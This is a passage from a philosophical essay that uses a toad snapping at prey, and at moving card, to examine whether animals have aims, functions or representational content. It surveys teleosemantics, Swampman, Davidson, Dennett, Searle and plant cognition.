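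A swamp toad could acquire functions in this way after a few meals. Millikan and Neander reject this because they think learning can build only on perceptual abilities that already have evolved functions. Neander says Swampman could at best "replica-learn".

Lalor thinks that Swampman could start having thoughts about things much sooner. He imagines that his copy appears when he is about to shoo away a fly, and that both then begin to move their hands. If there is also a fly near the copy, the copy will follow it with his eyes and keep waving, and Lalor thinks that the states controlling the movement are then about the fly. Some contact with the world is necessary. If the copy were moved to a different planet every instant, his states would not be about anything. On this suggestion, a swamp toad could be after a worm by the time it made its second turn. But if it were following a piece of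 card, the card would sustain the pursuit in the same way. So Lalor's suggestion gives the swamp toad a target quickly, but no reason to say that the target is prey.

### Functions from staying alive

Another approach bases functions on what an organism needs now. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) cites Nicholas Shea's theory of representation as a response to Swampman that relaxes the demand for an evolutionary history. Shea accepts that an outcome can become a function through natural selection, through learning, or by helping the organism to persist. Lipski also relies on persistence when he says that toads constantly lose energy and must replace it to stay intact.

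On a self-maintenance account, a part of an organism has a function if it helps keep the organism going and the organism in turn maintains that part. Snapping brings in food, the food keeps the toad alive, and the living toad maintains the eyes, nerves and tongue it snaps with. None of this requires ancestors, so a swamp toad would have a feeding mechanism from the start. The account also gives a reason to take prey, rather than moving shapes, as the target of snapping, since a toad that caught only card would starve.

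A candle flame also maintains itself, by melting the wax that fuels it and drawing in fresh air, but few people would say that it is trying to stay alight. Bickhard answers that an organism, unlike a flame, can switch to a different activity when its circumstances change. A toad, for example, can hunt, wait or flee.

Reproduction is a bigger problem for the self-maintenance account. In the mating season, male toads stop catching prey and turn towards females. This does nothing to keep the male alive, so it is hard to see how the behaviour could have a function on this account. Selected functions explain it easily, since males that mated left offspring. Defenders can reply that the whole line of descent maintains itself, not just the individual. But then they are relying on ancestors and offspring again, and the swamp toad's advances to females would have no function, at least until it had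 offspring.

Bickhard also thinks that an animal must be able to detect its own errors. *What does it mean to represent?* illustrates this with a person who mistakes a rope for a snake. Her representation is of snakes and not ropes because she could later find out that she was wrong. Toads meet this requirement only in part. A toad wipes its mouth after an unsuccessful snap just as it does after a meal, which suggests that it does not register the failure straight away. But after a painful encounter with a bee, it refuses bees in future. If an animal must be able to detect an error in order to make one, the toad was wrong about the bee but perhaps not about the card. It was wrong about both if its need for food is enough to make the snap at the card an error.

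## Sparse description: an aim without full semantic content

The history that makes prey the target of a toad's snap does not give the toad any thoughts about prey. Lipski calls representations that require so little of an animal "sparse" and contrasts them with "rich" ones, which depend on language, reasoning or social rules.

### Sparse and rich representations

Lipski calls a representation sparse if we can analyse it without mentioning symbols, such as words, pictures or written rules, and rich if we can explain it only by mentioning norms that shape a person's thinking, such as the rules of a language or of sound reasoning.

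Lipski compares a fear of snakes with a fear of a stock market crash. Both are fears of something, but a mouse can fear snakes as long as the signs of a snake make it behave fearfully, and evolution can explain why they do. To fear a stock market crash, someone has to know about shares and prices, which people learn about from what others say and write. Similarly, he thinks that an appetite for chocolate can be sparse but an appreciation of a mathematical proof cannot.

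A fear of snakes can also be rich. A herpetologist with a phobia might fear one species more than another because of what she has read about their venom.

Lipski's example of a pack of mozzarella shows why we sometimes have to mention symbols to explain behaviour. He wants to put the pack in the fridge the right way up, and he can tell which way that is only from the printing on it. Upright words share no physical property across all typefaces, so we can't explain what he does by his sensitivity to a particular shape and have to mention that he can read. The toad's response to prey, by contrast, depends on a few measurable features such as size, shape and direction of movement.

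People with rich representations can also respond to reasons. A person who mistakes a strip of card for a worm will change her mind if we tell her that we have just cut it out. Lipski remarks that good reasons will not persuade a thermostat to heat a room, and they would not persuade a toad either.

People have sparse representations too. Some cells in the hippocampus fire when an animal is in a particular place, and neuroscientists describe these cells as forming a map. A walker has to understand that the marks on a paper map stand for roads and hills, but the cells guide an animal by their physical properties alone, and nothing in the brain has to read them. Lipski makes a similar point about a student who learns English from a textbook. The textbook helps to cause what she later says, but her brain does not look up the rules in a textbook of its own.

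The same distinction applies to descriptions. A sparse description names an animal's target without crediting the animal with concepts, language or sensitivity to reasons. For example, "The toad is after the worm" is sparse, while "The toad has worked out that there is food ahead" is rich.

### What we can conclude from a sparse description

If a toad is after a worm, its hunt succeeds if it catches the worm and fails otherwise. We can also predict that the toad will probably turn left if the worm crawls left, and that it may snap again if it misses. These predictions hold only for a hungry toad outside the mating season, while the worm keeps moving. To predict that the toad will lose interest when the worm stops, we need to know what triggers the hunt as well as what its target is.

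The description does not justify saying that the toad has a concept of a worm. Someone with that concept can group worms together and distinguish them from beetles, whereas toads hunt both. Lipski considers a less demanding view of concepts, on which an animal could have a concept of flowers if it combined information from several senses and so reacted consistently to different flowers. By this standard, a toad might have a very modest concept of prey, though even this is doubtful because a hunting toad relies so heavily on a few visible features.

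We also cannot conclude that the toad has other beliefs about worms, such as that they live in soil. We cannot conclude that it draws inferences either. A person who believes that there is a worm ahead and that worms are edible can infer that there is something edible ahead. Toads probably come closest to this when they refuse bumblebees after being stung. A change in what the toad responds to would produce the same refusal without any inference, though the refusal looks like a conclusion drawn from experience.

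The substitution test shows how a sparse description differs from a report of belief. Suppose a toad is after a particular woodlouse, which happens to be the oldest in the garden. In Scotland people call woodlice "slaters", a word that many English gardeners don't know. Suppose also that every small thing that moves lengthwise in this garden is an edible animal. The table shows what happens when we replace one phrase with another.

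| Replacement | "The toad is after ..." | "The gardener believes that she can see ..." |
|---|---|---|
| "that woodlouse" with "the oldest woodlouse in the garden" | Stays true | Can become false |
| "a woodlouse" with "a slater" | Stays true | Can become false |
| "a small edible animal" with "a small thing moving lengthwise" | Can become false | Can become false |

Unlike the gardener, the toad has no beliefs about what a slater is, so the word we use for slaters makes no difference to what the toad is after. But being edible and moving lengthwise are different properties, even in a garden where they always occur together. If the toad's mechanism exists because it brought in food, the toad is after the small animal as food, whatever word we use for food.

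Sparse descriptions are therefore finer-grained than a list of the things the toad catches, but coarser-grained than a report of belief. Substitution fails in the last row because of the biological facts that fix the target, so we do not have to suppose that the toad thinks of its prey in one way rather than another.

### A tension in Lipski's account

Lipski describes sparse representation in three ways that are hard to reconcile. He first calls it a purely causal notion. Two pages later he says that both sparse and rich notions are teleological, meaning that they involve aims, and that the aims in sparse cases are usually biological functions. Later he says that our fear of snakes would not be intentional at all if it consisted only of processing certain stimuli, forming memories and avoiding snakes. In his view, it becomes intentional only once we have something that signifies a snake,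 such as a word or a grunt.

The purely causal version cannot support what we want to say about the toad, because a state that represented whatever caused it could never be mistaken. Lipski himself rejects this version. In discussing neuroscience, he argues that if causes were all that linked nerve cells to the things they represent, we could drop the word "represent" and just talk about causes.

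The requirement for symbols raises another problem, because Lipski does not make clear who must have them. If the animal must have them, no toad has ever had a target. If someone else can have them instead, toads had no targets until people began to talk about toads. But toads were catching prey long before people existed, and their hunts succeeded or failed even then. We need symbols to describe a hunt, just as we need them to describe a volcano, but that does not mean there were no hunts before symbols existed.

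Lipski imposes the requirement because, without symbols, we could describe all our dealings with snakes completely as causes and effects. But he compared the toad's nervous system with a row of dominoes to show that a complete causal description leaves out what a mechanism is for. If that is right, a complete causal description of the mouse's fear of snakes also leaves out what that fear is for.

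The toad case needs the functional version, which lets us specify the target by the mechanism's job without mentioning symbols. Lipski relies on this version when he discusses the toad in detail, since he bases the toad's aim on its evolutionary history.

Much of the tension disappears if we separate aim from content. Lipski uses "intentional" both for being aimed at something and for having content. Someone could consistently hold that a toad's function is enough to give it an aim, and that content appears only in creatures with symbols, although philosophers who derive content from biological functions would reject the second claim.

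### Davidson on animal belief

Donald Davidson thought that an animal without language could not have beliefs at all. His best-known example, which he took from the philosopher Norman Malcolm, is a dog that chases a cat. The dog barks up an oak tree, but the cat has actually gone up a maple. Most people would say that the dog believes the cat is in the oak. Davidson's argument against this, which he set out most fully in *Rational Animals* (1982), goes roughly as follows:

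1. We identify a belief by its connections to other beliefs. To believe that a cat is up an oak tree, the dog would need many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, that they have leaves or needles, and that they burn. There is no fixed list, but without many such beliefs there would be no reason to say that the belief was about a tree.
2. Nothing that a dog does gives us reason to attribute such a network of beliefs to it.
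3. To have any belief, a creature must also understand that beliefs can be wrong, so it needs the concept of a belief.
4. A creature can acquire this concept only by communicating in a language, because it has to compare its own view of a shared world with somebody else's.
5. A creature without language therefore has no beliefs.

Davidson supported the third step with the example of surprise. Suppose he believes there is a coin in his pocket, then empties the pocket and finds none. To be surprised in his sense, he must notice that his earlier belief differs from his present one. An animal can be startled by an empty food bowl without noticing any such difference.

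A common reply is that the first two steps show only that the dog does not share our concept of a tree. It may have a smaller network of its own, in which trees are things that cats can run up and dogs cannot. "The cat is in the oak" would then be an imperfect translation of the dog's belief, but the dog would still have a belief to translate. Lipski similarly thinks we should allow that mice fear snakes, provided we credit them with a much thinner concept of a snake than ours.

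The third step is hard to reconcile with the evidence about young children. Three-year-olds usually fail tests that ask them to predict what someone with a false belief will do, which suggests that they do not fully understand that beliefs can be false. Yet hardly anyone doubts that three-year-olds have beliefs. Davidson could answer that they are at least learning a language, but that would make language itself the requirement, and he needs the concept of belief to explain why language matters. The fourth step is also open to doubt. Conversation is an obvious way to discover that other people see things differently, but it is hard to show that it is the only way.

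These replies support attributing beliefs to dogs more than to toads. A dog recognises people, food and places by several senses, remembers them, and uses them in many different activities. If we tried to describe a toad's network of beliefs about prey, we could include little beyond the belief that prey is to be snapped at. So even someone who rejects Davidson's argument may agree with him about the toad.

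His argument does not undermine the claim that the toad is after prey, because he sets out requirements for having a belief, and a sparse description does not attribute one.

### Sort of believing

Daniel Dennett accepts something like Davidson's requirements for full-fledged belief, according to Lipski, but he also allows weaker forms of belief. His example is a young child who "sort of" believes that her daddy is a doctor although she does not fully understand what a daddy or a doctor is. He thinks a robot can likewise sort of believe that there is an open door ahead. He jokingly calls what such systems have "hemi-semi-demi-proto-quasi-pseudo intentionality".

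Dennett defends these attributions on the grounds that they help scientists form hypotheses and break complicated systems into simpler parts. He points out that Robinson Crusoe does not have to wonder how his cabbages will react when he approaches, but would have to consider how another agent on the island might respond to him.

Lipski cautions that when we attribute a belief to someone who lacks the full concept, only some of the usual predictions hold. If the child is asked what her father does, she will say that he is a doctor, but she will not conclude that he has been to medical school.

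If we say that a toad sort of believes there is food in front of it, we can predict that it will turn towards the food and snap if it is hungry. But it will not remember later that the food was there, or look for another way to use this information, as a person might. Once we drop the predictions that fail, the rest are nearly the same as those we get by saying that the toad is after food. Dennett's description is not wrong, but here "sort of believes" adds little except a warning not to take "believes" literally.

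### What was wrong with snapping at the card

Philosophers who agree that the card fooled the toad can still disagree about what went wrong. On Ruth Millikan's version of teleosemantics, the signal that set off the snap had a simple content, that there was food at a certain place, and the signal was false. Mann and Pain describe a frog that snaps at a shadow in these terms. When the moving dot is a fly, the frog's signal is true, and when the dot is a shadow, it is false. (Karen Neander, who thinks the content concerns a moving shape, would say that the toad's signal was true and only the snap went wrong.)

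Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin distinguish directedness with content from a more basic kind without it, which they call "ur-intentionality". In their view, an animal's history determines what its behaviour targets, but the animal does not represent the target as being any particular way. A toad that snaps at a piece of card therefore misses its target without representing anything falsely.

Hutto developed this idea further with the philosopher Glenda Satne. *The Primacy of Skilled Intentionality* (Kiverstein and Rietveld, 2015) traces its appeal for them to a problem with explaining content by social practices, as some philosophers had tried to do. Such practices, which include correcting one another's words, seem to require creatures that are already directed at the world and at each other. Hutto and Satne propose that evolution and learning first set animals up "to be set off" by certain features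 of their surroundings. Social animals can then set one another up, which eventually makes language possible, and content arises with language.

Dennett would give a third answer, that the toad sort of believed there was food in front of it and that this belief was sort of false. He would see no need to ask whether the toad really had a false representation, as long as this description helped us understand and predict what it did.

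Kiverstein and Rietveld agree with Hutto and Satne that there can be directedness without content, but they describe it as "skilled intentionality", an animal's responsiveness to the opportunities for action in its surroundings. Their simplest example is a tick. It hangs from a branch until it smells butyric acid, found on the skin of mammals, and then lets go. If it lands on fur, it runs about until it finds warm skin, and then it burrows. Only smell, touch and warmth matter to it, and each leads straight to an action.

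According to Kiverstein and Rietveld, such animals meet a standard other than truth. An animal can have a better or worse "grip" on its situation, and it appreciates when its grip is inadequate. This is plausible for a girl learning to ride a bicycle, another of their examples, who feels that she is losing her balance and corrects it. It is harder to apply to the toad with the card, which wipes its mouth as usual and may not notice its failure. If it does not, we need a standard for the snap that does not depend on the toad's noticing, and the snap's biological function provides one.

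### Whether functions can provide truth conditions

Hutto and Myin's main reason for denying content to simple animals is what they call the "hard problem of content", the problem of explaining in scientific terms how anything can represent the world truly or falsely. They argue that biological functions cannot solve it. Their argument, as Mann and Pain present it, is directed at theories that try to build content out of two ingredients, correlation and function. Applied to the toad, it runs as follows:

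1. Smoke correlates with fire, and the number of rings in a tree trunk correlates with the tree's age. But smoke is neither true nor false, and nor are tree rings.
2. The firing of certain cells in the toad's brain correlates, less perfectly, with the presence of prey. This correlation alone does not make the firing true or false either.
3. Natural selection may have given the cells the function of firing when prey is present.
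4. But something can fail to perform its function without being false. A heart that stops pumping has failed, but it has not made a mistake about anything.
5. So adding a function to a correlation gives us failure, but not falsehood.

Hutto and Myin conclude that we must either give up explaining content scientifically or give up the idea that the most basic minds have content. They choose the second option.

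Mann and Pain accept that correlation and function together are not enough for content, but reply that some theories, including Millikan's, do not rely on correlation. Millikan begins with two systems that have adapted to each other, one producing a signal and the other using it. For example, honeybees that have found food perform a dance, which other bees use to find the food. These other bees can succeed only if features of the dance correspond to the food's location. The dance is supposed to have that correspondence, and it is true if there is food at the corresponding place.

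In the toad, we can treat the visual system as the producer of the signal and the system that controls the snap as its user. Let s(p) be the signal that makes the toad snap at place p. Snapping at p has benefited toads when there was food at p, so the rule is

s(p) is true if and only if there is food at p.

Millikan's rule also covers lucky accidents. Suppose a cell in the toad's brain misfires and produces s(p) although the toad has seen nothing, and a beetle happens to be at p. The toad snaps and gets a meal. The beetle and the signal were not reliably connected on this occasion, but the signal was true, and its truth explains why the snap succeeded. Mann and Pain think a theory of content should allow for such cases, as we do when somebody's wild guess turns out to be right.

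The philosopher Michael Rescorla objected that a signal could correspond to the world and guide behaviour in this way without having truth conditions. Mann and Pain answer that he does not explain what else it would need. This complaint is fair, but it does not show that nothing else is needed. Millikan's rule specifies when a snap will succeed, and critics can still ask why a condition for success should count as a condition for truth.

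John Haugeland tried to specify what is missing. He imagined a species of bird that lives among butterflies, some of which are poisonous. Most of the poisonous ones are yellow, and the birds have evolved to avoid yellow butterflies. An unusual pattern of red and green stripes triggers the same response, although butterflies with these stripes are generally safe to eat. Haugeland argued that we cannot say the birds mistake the stripes for yellow, because every healthy member of the species responds this way and so no bird is doing anything abnormal.

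The card seems to present the same problem, because healthy toads in general snap at it. But we can define a mistake by the benefit that explains why toads snap at such things, which was food, rather than by departure from what healthy toads do. Likewise, the birds' avoidance of yellow butterflies was useful because it protected them from poison. When they reject a striped butterfly, they reject a safe meal as if it were poisonous. Haugeland may be right that nothing in the birds' biology makes yellow the target, but poison is a better candidate.

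For Haugeland, a creature that represents things must also be committed to their behaving consistently, and must be prepared to check. A person who suspects that a butterfly is not really yellow can look at it in better light or measure its colour with an instrument. Toads do nothing like this. Mann and Pain suggest that such commitments might themselves be products of functions, including functions that come from learning or culture. Even if they are right, toads would still lack these commitments, so the suggestion would not help anyone who wants to credit toads with content in Haugeland's sense.

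Mann and Pain raise the worry that the dispute is only about words. Hutto and Myin agree with Millikan about how the frog's visual system and reflexes evolved together, and they also use biological functions to explain what counts as a failure. Unlike Millikan, they do not call the failed signal false. The two sides agree on everything we need to say what the toad was after.

Hutto and Myin also require a state with content to represent its object in a particular way, as Ava's belief presents Venus as Hesperus and not as Phosphorus. This requirement makes the dispute more than verbal. Mann and Pain reply that Millikan's theory does not have to provide such ways of presenting an object, because she explains beliefs like Ava's without them.

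Toads do not seem to raise this issue. The closest case to Ava's is a toad that pursues a moving worm and ignores the same worm once it stops. But the loss of the trigger can explain this change, so we don't have to suppose that the toad thinks of one worm in two ways.

### Whether an aim requires a way of presenting its object

Zipoli Caiani (2022), in *Intelligence involves intensionality*, argues that Hutto and Myin cannot explain even simple goals without appealing to how those goals are presented. Oedipus wanted to marry the Queen of Thebes but not his mother, although they were the same woman. Zipoli Caiani thinks that goals in general depend on presentation in this way, including those of creatures without language.

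His main example concerns human ancestors who made stone flakes by the Levallois technique, which Hutto and Myin had used as an example of intelligent behaviour without content. Suppose that in one ancestor's surroundings, every white stone is suitable for the technique and no other stone is. She picks one up. If her goal is the final state that her behaviour tends to bring about, then picking up a suitable stone and picking up a white stone are the same goal, since they end in the same state.

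Zipoli Caiani gives two reasons for treating getting a white stone and getting a suitable stone as different goals. If the surroundings changed so that some white stones were unsuitable, the two goals would lead to different results. And when someone who wants a suitable stone picks one up, she succeeds because it is suitable, not because it is white. He concludes that we have to describe her as seeking the stone either as white or as suitable, and that this means attributing content to her.

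Hutto and Myin could answer that the ancestor's history determines what she is aiming at, because it explains why she picks up such stones. Zipoli Caiani objects that this is circular. If her present behaviour has a goal only because her past behaviour had the same goal, we have not explained how any behaviour comes to have one.

The circularity objection fails because selected functions depend only on past effects, so the past behaviour need not have been aimed at anything. When the first toads snapped at small moving things, the food they caught could help them survive and reproduce even if they were not after food. Their snapping could acquire a target through those effects.

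Zipoli Caiani is right that a final state of affairs is not enough to identify a goal. When a toad catches a worm, "prey in its mouth" and "a small moving object in its mouth" describe the same final state. But only the first description mentions the property that gave the mechanism its function. This difference is enough to distinguish the two targets without attributing to the toad a way of thinking about either.

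As Zipoli Caiani's first reason suggests, we could try to find out how the toad presents its target by testing it with objects that have only one of the two properties. This works well for the ancestor. We could offer her white stones that shatter and dark stones that flake properly, and see which she learns to choose. A toad in such a test snaps at moving card and ignores motionless food. If this behaviour revealed how the toad presented its target, the target would be a moving shape, and the card would have been exactly what the toad was after.

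Zipoli Caiani places his view close to Dennett's. He holds only that we need to attribute content to explain intelligent behaviour, not that there are representations inside the animal's head. He also leaves open that some simple behaviour is not intelligent and can do without content. The toad's snap may be such behaviour, but his argument about goals does not depend on intelligence. If it worked for the stone-gatherer, it would apply to anything with a goal, including a toad that learns nothing from its failure and snaps at the next piece of card.

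## Whether the description adds anything to the causal story

Suppose neuroscientists had finished the work that Ewert began. Given the light on a toad's retina and the state of its brain, they could calculate which cells in its tectum would fire and which muscles would contract, and so predict every turn and snap. Telling them that the toad was after the worm would not help them predict its next movement.

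On this view, describing the toad by its target adds nothing to the causal explanation of its behaviour. Fodor's narrow view supports a similar conclusion about a single snap, but this objection is stronger because it covers the whole pattern of behaviour. The map in the tectum explains why the toad turns towards the worm wherever the worm is. The neuroscientists would also predict the toad's behaviour better than someone who knew only what toads were after, since they would expect the toad to snap at a strip of card.

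### Representations and relays

William Ramsey makes a similar complaint about the representations that scientists posit inside the head. In *Demands on a representational theory*, the opening chapter of his book *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), he compares them to the celestial spheres of early astronomy. In Ptolemy's system the stars travelled round the Earth, and a solid sphere kept them in their places. Copernicus had the Earth spin instead, so the stars no longer needed anything to hold them, yet astronomers kept the spheres for decades. Ramsey thinks representations help explain thinking in theories that treat it as the manipulation of symbols, but that in many newer theories scientists still use the word for inner states that have some other function.

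Ramsey suggests trying to imagine an account of a mental ability that uses no representations. It would probably mention inner states that respond to particular inputs. But many scientists would say that such states represent those inputs, which would make the account representational. He concludes that "representation" now often means little more than an inner state that causes something.

Akagi (2018), in *Representation Re-construed*, explains that Ramsey objects to the rule that a state represents whatever regularly and reliably causes it. By this rule, certain cells in a frog's brain represent flies, and part of a Venus flytrap represents its prey. Ramsey would call such states relays, since they respond to one thing and set off another. Giving them a function doesn't make them representations, because an electrical relay has a function too.

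Ewert's account of the T5.2 cells closely fits the description of a relay. Other cells excite or inhibit them, they fire, and the toad snaps. Ramsey's demand is therefore a serious problem for anyone who says that these cells represent prey. A sparse description doesn't posit anything inside the toad, so the demand doesn't apply to it directly. But we can fairly ask that an aim, too, explain something that a relay could not.

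Ward (2026) proposes an answer to Ramsey for directive states, which steer a system towards an outcome as desires do. Saying that such a state represents an outcome explains something only if the state can help bring about that outcome through different kinds of behaviour. The burst of firing that releases a snap probably fails this test, because it leads to only one kind of movement. Hunger is more likely to pass, since a hungry toad may turn, walk or wait, depending on where its prey is.

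### Burge on perception

Tyler Burge argues in *Origins of Perception* that perceptual states have conditions of accuracy, whereas states that merely register information do not. Requiring such conditions for representation rules out most relays. Burge also denies that biological function can supply these conditions. According to Sims in *A Continuum of Intentionality*, Burge holds that what makes a perception accurate is different from what helps an animal survive. A predator-detecting mechanism that responds to harmless shadows may be wrong most of the time and still serve its function well.

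Burge thinks we should attribute conditions of accuracy only where we need them to explain something, and he thinks we need them to explain perceptual constancies. These are abilities to respond to the same property even when sensory stimulation changes. In size constancy, for example, an animal recognises a beetle's real size at different distances. To explain this, psychologists suppose that the animal's visual system estimates the size, and an estimate can be right or wrong.

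Toads have size constancy, so by Burge's criterion they seem to perceive the size of the things they hunt. Sims reports that Burge tentatively extends perception as far as spiders and their relatives, so this result would not surprise him. A sceptic could reply that a toad merely combines the size of an image with a cue to distance, and so is a more elaborate relay. A review of Burge's book *Origins of Objectivity* objects that his arguments centre too much on vision. That matters little for toads, but might for a tick that finds its host by smell and warmth.

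Even if toads pass Burge's test, they may not perceive anything as prey. Size constancy concerns how big a thing is, not whether it is edible. As on Neander's theory, a toad that snaps at a strip of card may have seen it accurately, in which case the content of its perception cannot explain why the snap was a mistake.

### Why toads have the mechanism

The neuroscientists' account explains how a toad snaps but not why there are animals that snap at such things. The answer to that question involves prey, because snapping fed the ancestors of today's toads.

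Lipski gives the example of an animal that avoids red mushrooms with white dots because they are usually poisonous. We cannot explain why it should avoid them by mentioning only the colours it sees. Explaining the avoidance by the poison also makes a claim about the past, which could be wrong. If the animal's ancestors had lived where everything was nourishing, it would be false that the animal has this avoidance mechanism because it needs to tell food from poison.

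An objector could rightly say that this is only more causal history, but Shea would welcome that. He thinks the content of an inner state depends on which environmental conditions causally explain why the mechanism became stable, however hard that explanation is to follow. The same reasoning applies to aims. Prey belongs in the causal story once the story includes the toad's ancestors, so naming the target adds nothing only if we limit the story to what happens inside the toad.

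This reply relies on the mechanism's function, so we do not need to suppose that any toad has ever represented prey as prey. But it explains the mechanism by the prey that toads ate long ago, and so gives the worm now in front of the toad no special part in producing this snap.

### What different hunters have in common

In another example that Lipski quotes, a physicist says that heat makes a gas expand, and a biologist says that heat makes a mammal sweat. The biologist adds that sweating has the function of keeping the animal's temperature steady, but nobody would say that the gas's expansion has a function. Once we know the function of sweating, we can see what it has in common with panting or moving into the shade, although they involve different movements and organs.

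"Going for prey" groups behaviour in the same way. The benefit is modest within a single toad, because nearly every hunt begins with the same kind of trigger and Bennett's single-mechanism test is hard to pass. The benefit is greater across species. Damage to the pretectum has opposite effects in toads and zebrafish larvae, and a description of their circuits would emphasise their differences, but "going for prey" describes the hunting of both animals.

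A shared name explains something only if we can say something general about the things it covers. The earlier calculation about wasted snaps is general in this way, since it applies to a toad, a zebrafish or a chameleon, whatever cells the animal uses. We could not state its rule in terms of retinas and muscles, because what the animal gains or loses by snapping depends on whether it catches the prey.

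The rule requires that the animals' behaviour can succeed or fail at getting something that benefits them. This requires an aim and a function but no content, since a predator that represented nothing would still do badly if it wasted too many attempts.

### Predicting behaviour in new circumstances

If we know what an animal is after, we can often predict what it will do in a situation we have not seen. The table compares what we would predict about a hungry toad from its target alone with what we would predict from its trigger alone.

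| New circumstance | Prediction from the target, prey | Prediction from the trigger, a small shape moving lengthwise | What toads usually do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worm crawls on during a turn | Turns again | Turns again | Turn again |
| The worm stops moving | Keeps going for it | Loses interest | Lose interest |
| There is a fence in the way | Finds a way round | Walks straight at the worm | Walk round the end |
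| A bumblebee like one that stung the toad comes near | Leaves it alone | Snaps | Refuse it |

Someone who knew both the target and the trigger would predict the toad's behaviour much better than someone who knew only one. We would mispredict its response to the motionless worm if we knew only the target, and to the fence and the bee if we knew only the trigger.

The neuroscientists would get all four cases right, because their account includes how barriers and past stings affect the brain. Prediction is therefore a weak reply to the full objection. It shows that the target is useful to people who lack a complete account of the toad's brain, and nobody has one yet. We can predict the fence case from the pattern of the toad's behaviour, but for the bee we also need to know that the toad hunts for food. None of the predictions requires the toad to represent its prey.

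### Making sense of error

Lipski also imagines a poisonous mushroom that has lost its red parts through damage. The animal that avoids red mushrooms eats it. Nothing went wrong inside the animal, since it saw no red and so had no reaction to suppress. We can call this a mistake only if we mention the poison as well as the colour.

The animal fell ill because it ate poison, and calling the meal a mistake does not add another cause. Likewise, a toad in a room full of moving pieces of card would starve for lack of food, and we can explain that without saying that it failed at anything.

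Calling some snaps errors does distinguish them from snaps that bring food, and selection would not have kept the mechanism if too many snaps had failed. The distinction between success and error therefore helps explain why toads have the mechanism, but the mechanism's function is again enough to draw that distinction. We need content only if we want to say that the toad perceived or believed something false.

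### Whether observers supply the aim

If the case for aims depends this much on functions, it is weaker if functions exist only in our minds, as John Searle thinks they do. In *Social Ontology*, Searle (2006) distinguishes features of the world that depend on us from features that do not. A rough test is whether a fact could have held if there had never been any conscious agents. The Earth and the moon could still have attracted each other, but a piece of paper could not have been a twenty-dollar bill, because people have to treat it as money.

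Searle's argument that functions depend on observers goes as follows:

1. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. As far as causes are concerned, these are both simply effects.
2. To call pumping the heart's function is to say that it serves a purpose, which goes beyond saying that the heart causes it.
3. A purpose depends on what somebody values. We say that hearts are for pumping because we value life and survival.
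4. If we thought that the most important thing was to glorify God by thumping, the heart's function would be to thump.
5. All functions are therefore relative to observers.

*The Construction of Social Reality* (1995) makes the same claim about tools. *Screwdriver Philosophy* quotes Searle's statement in that book that functions are "never intrinsic but are always observer relative". If he is right, and an aim depends on a function, a toad in a world without conscious agents would turn and snap but would have no aim. He allows that the attitudes of other animals can provide functions. A toad that wanted food might therefore give its own snap a purpose, but we would then have to attribute wants to it.

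The third step is the weak point. On the selected-function account, what hearts are for depends on why animals have them now. People who valued thumping above everything could discover that hearts are for pumping and regret it, but their values would not change why animals have hearts. If Searle insisted that "function" always includes a purpose that somebody values, we could drop the word and say that the toad's aim depends on the history of selection. That claim would pass his test.

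Lipski replies differently, suggesting that "observer-relativity" be replaced with "organism-relativity", since what a mechanism is for depends on the organism that has it, including its needs and evolutionary history. A worm, for example, is food for a toad but not for a cow. Being relative to a toad does not make a fact subjective, so on this view toads were after prey before there was anyone to watch them.

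Lipski's reply works only if biologists can say which facts about organisms fix a function, and renaming the relativity does not identify those facts. The selected-function account is at least a proposal about which facts do.

Even if Searle were right, we could still be correct or mistaken about what toads are after. He emphasises that people can have objective knowledge of facts that depend on attitudes. For example, anyone who thinks a twenty-dollar bill is worth nothing in a shop is mistaken.

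### Dennett's real patterns

Dennett's approach seems at first to make aims depend on observers too. To take his "intentional stance" towards something, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its needs, and then predict that it will act to get what it wants. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict this way has beliefs and desires, at least of a modest kind. In a passage from 1987 that Lipski quotes, he adds that an inner state counts as a representation only because of its role in regulating the behaviour of such a system.

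Bennett complained that this gave biologists too little guidance. Dennett had worried that the best evidence of intelligence comes from unusual episodes, which scientists distrust as anecdotes, and he had suggested collecting many of them. Bennett replied that biologists should instead look for the kind of regularity his own test requires. Without such a theory, he thought, the intentional stance was "a kind of dim poetry" that expressed only a liking for one way of talking.

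In his 1991 paper "Real Patterns", Dennett argued that the success of the stance depends on something in the world. He proposed that a pattern is real if using it lets us describe the data more briefly than listing every item. He illustrated this with the Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off by a simple rule. Some groups of five squares, called gliders, keep returning to the same shape as they travel across the grid, whether or not anyone is watching. Someone who follows the gliders can predict what will happen with far less work than someone who calculates each square separately.

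The toad's behaviour contains a pattern in this sense. We can say that the toad goes for the worm instead of listing a turn for every position of the worm. The pattern would have been there even if nobody had ever observed a toad and taken the intentional stance towards it. Dennett's defence therefore answers the charge that aims exist only in the observer's mind.

Looking for the briefest description is less helpful for choosing a target. "It goes for small shapes moving lengthwise" and "it goes for prey" both describe the toad's behaviour briefly, though under the second, its snaps at card count as errors. Dennett accepts that a real pattern can have exceptions, and that two descriptions can fit the same behaviour about equally well, with no further fact to settle which is right. The toad's target might be unsettled if the briefest description of its movements were all we had, but the history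 of the mechanism gives us a reason to choose prey.

### Bacteria and plants

If a systematic pattern and a function are enough for an aim, then many organisms have aims, including plants and the bacteria that follow their internal magnets down to the sediment. Fred Adams thinks scientists do harm when they apply a similarly generous standard to cognition. In a 2018 paper on what he calls the "cognition wars", he argues that plants and bacteria respond to information without thinking.

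Adams requires states with conceptual content, the kind of content that beliefs have. Sims explains this with his example of a warm room. A person who feels the temperature rise also senses the rising average energy of the air's molecules, because these are the same thing. But she can think that the room is getting warmer without thinking about molecules. According to Adams, cognition begins only at the level of thought. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo, in *Are plants cognitive?*, report that he compares a plant whose leaves fold in the cold to a garage door that stops when its sensor detects an object. He does not object to the intentional stance towards plants as a useful metaphor, only to taking it literally.

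Segundo-Ortin and Calvo reply that plants are much more flexible than garage doors, and they describe several experiments:

- Li and Zhang grew seedlings of thale cress in a bottle with ordinary jelly above and salty jelly below. The roots grew down at first, but they curved upwards before they reached the salty layer.
- Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh divided the roots of pea plants between two pots. One pot had a constant supply of nutrients and the other a variable supply. The plants grew more roots in the constant pot if it provided enough to live on, and more in the variable pot if it did not.
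- A species of mallow turns its leaves during the night to face the coming sunrise. It continues to do this for several days when it cannot track the sun.

Adams doubts that the mallow anticipates sunrise in the relevant sense, because he thinks anticipation requires a representation of the future. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo reply that he conflates what the plant does with how it does it. They also admit that simple rules might explain some of the results. For instance, a high concentration of salt might just override a root's response to gravity.

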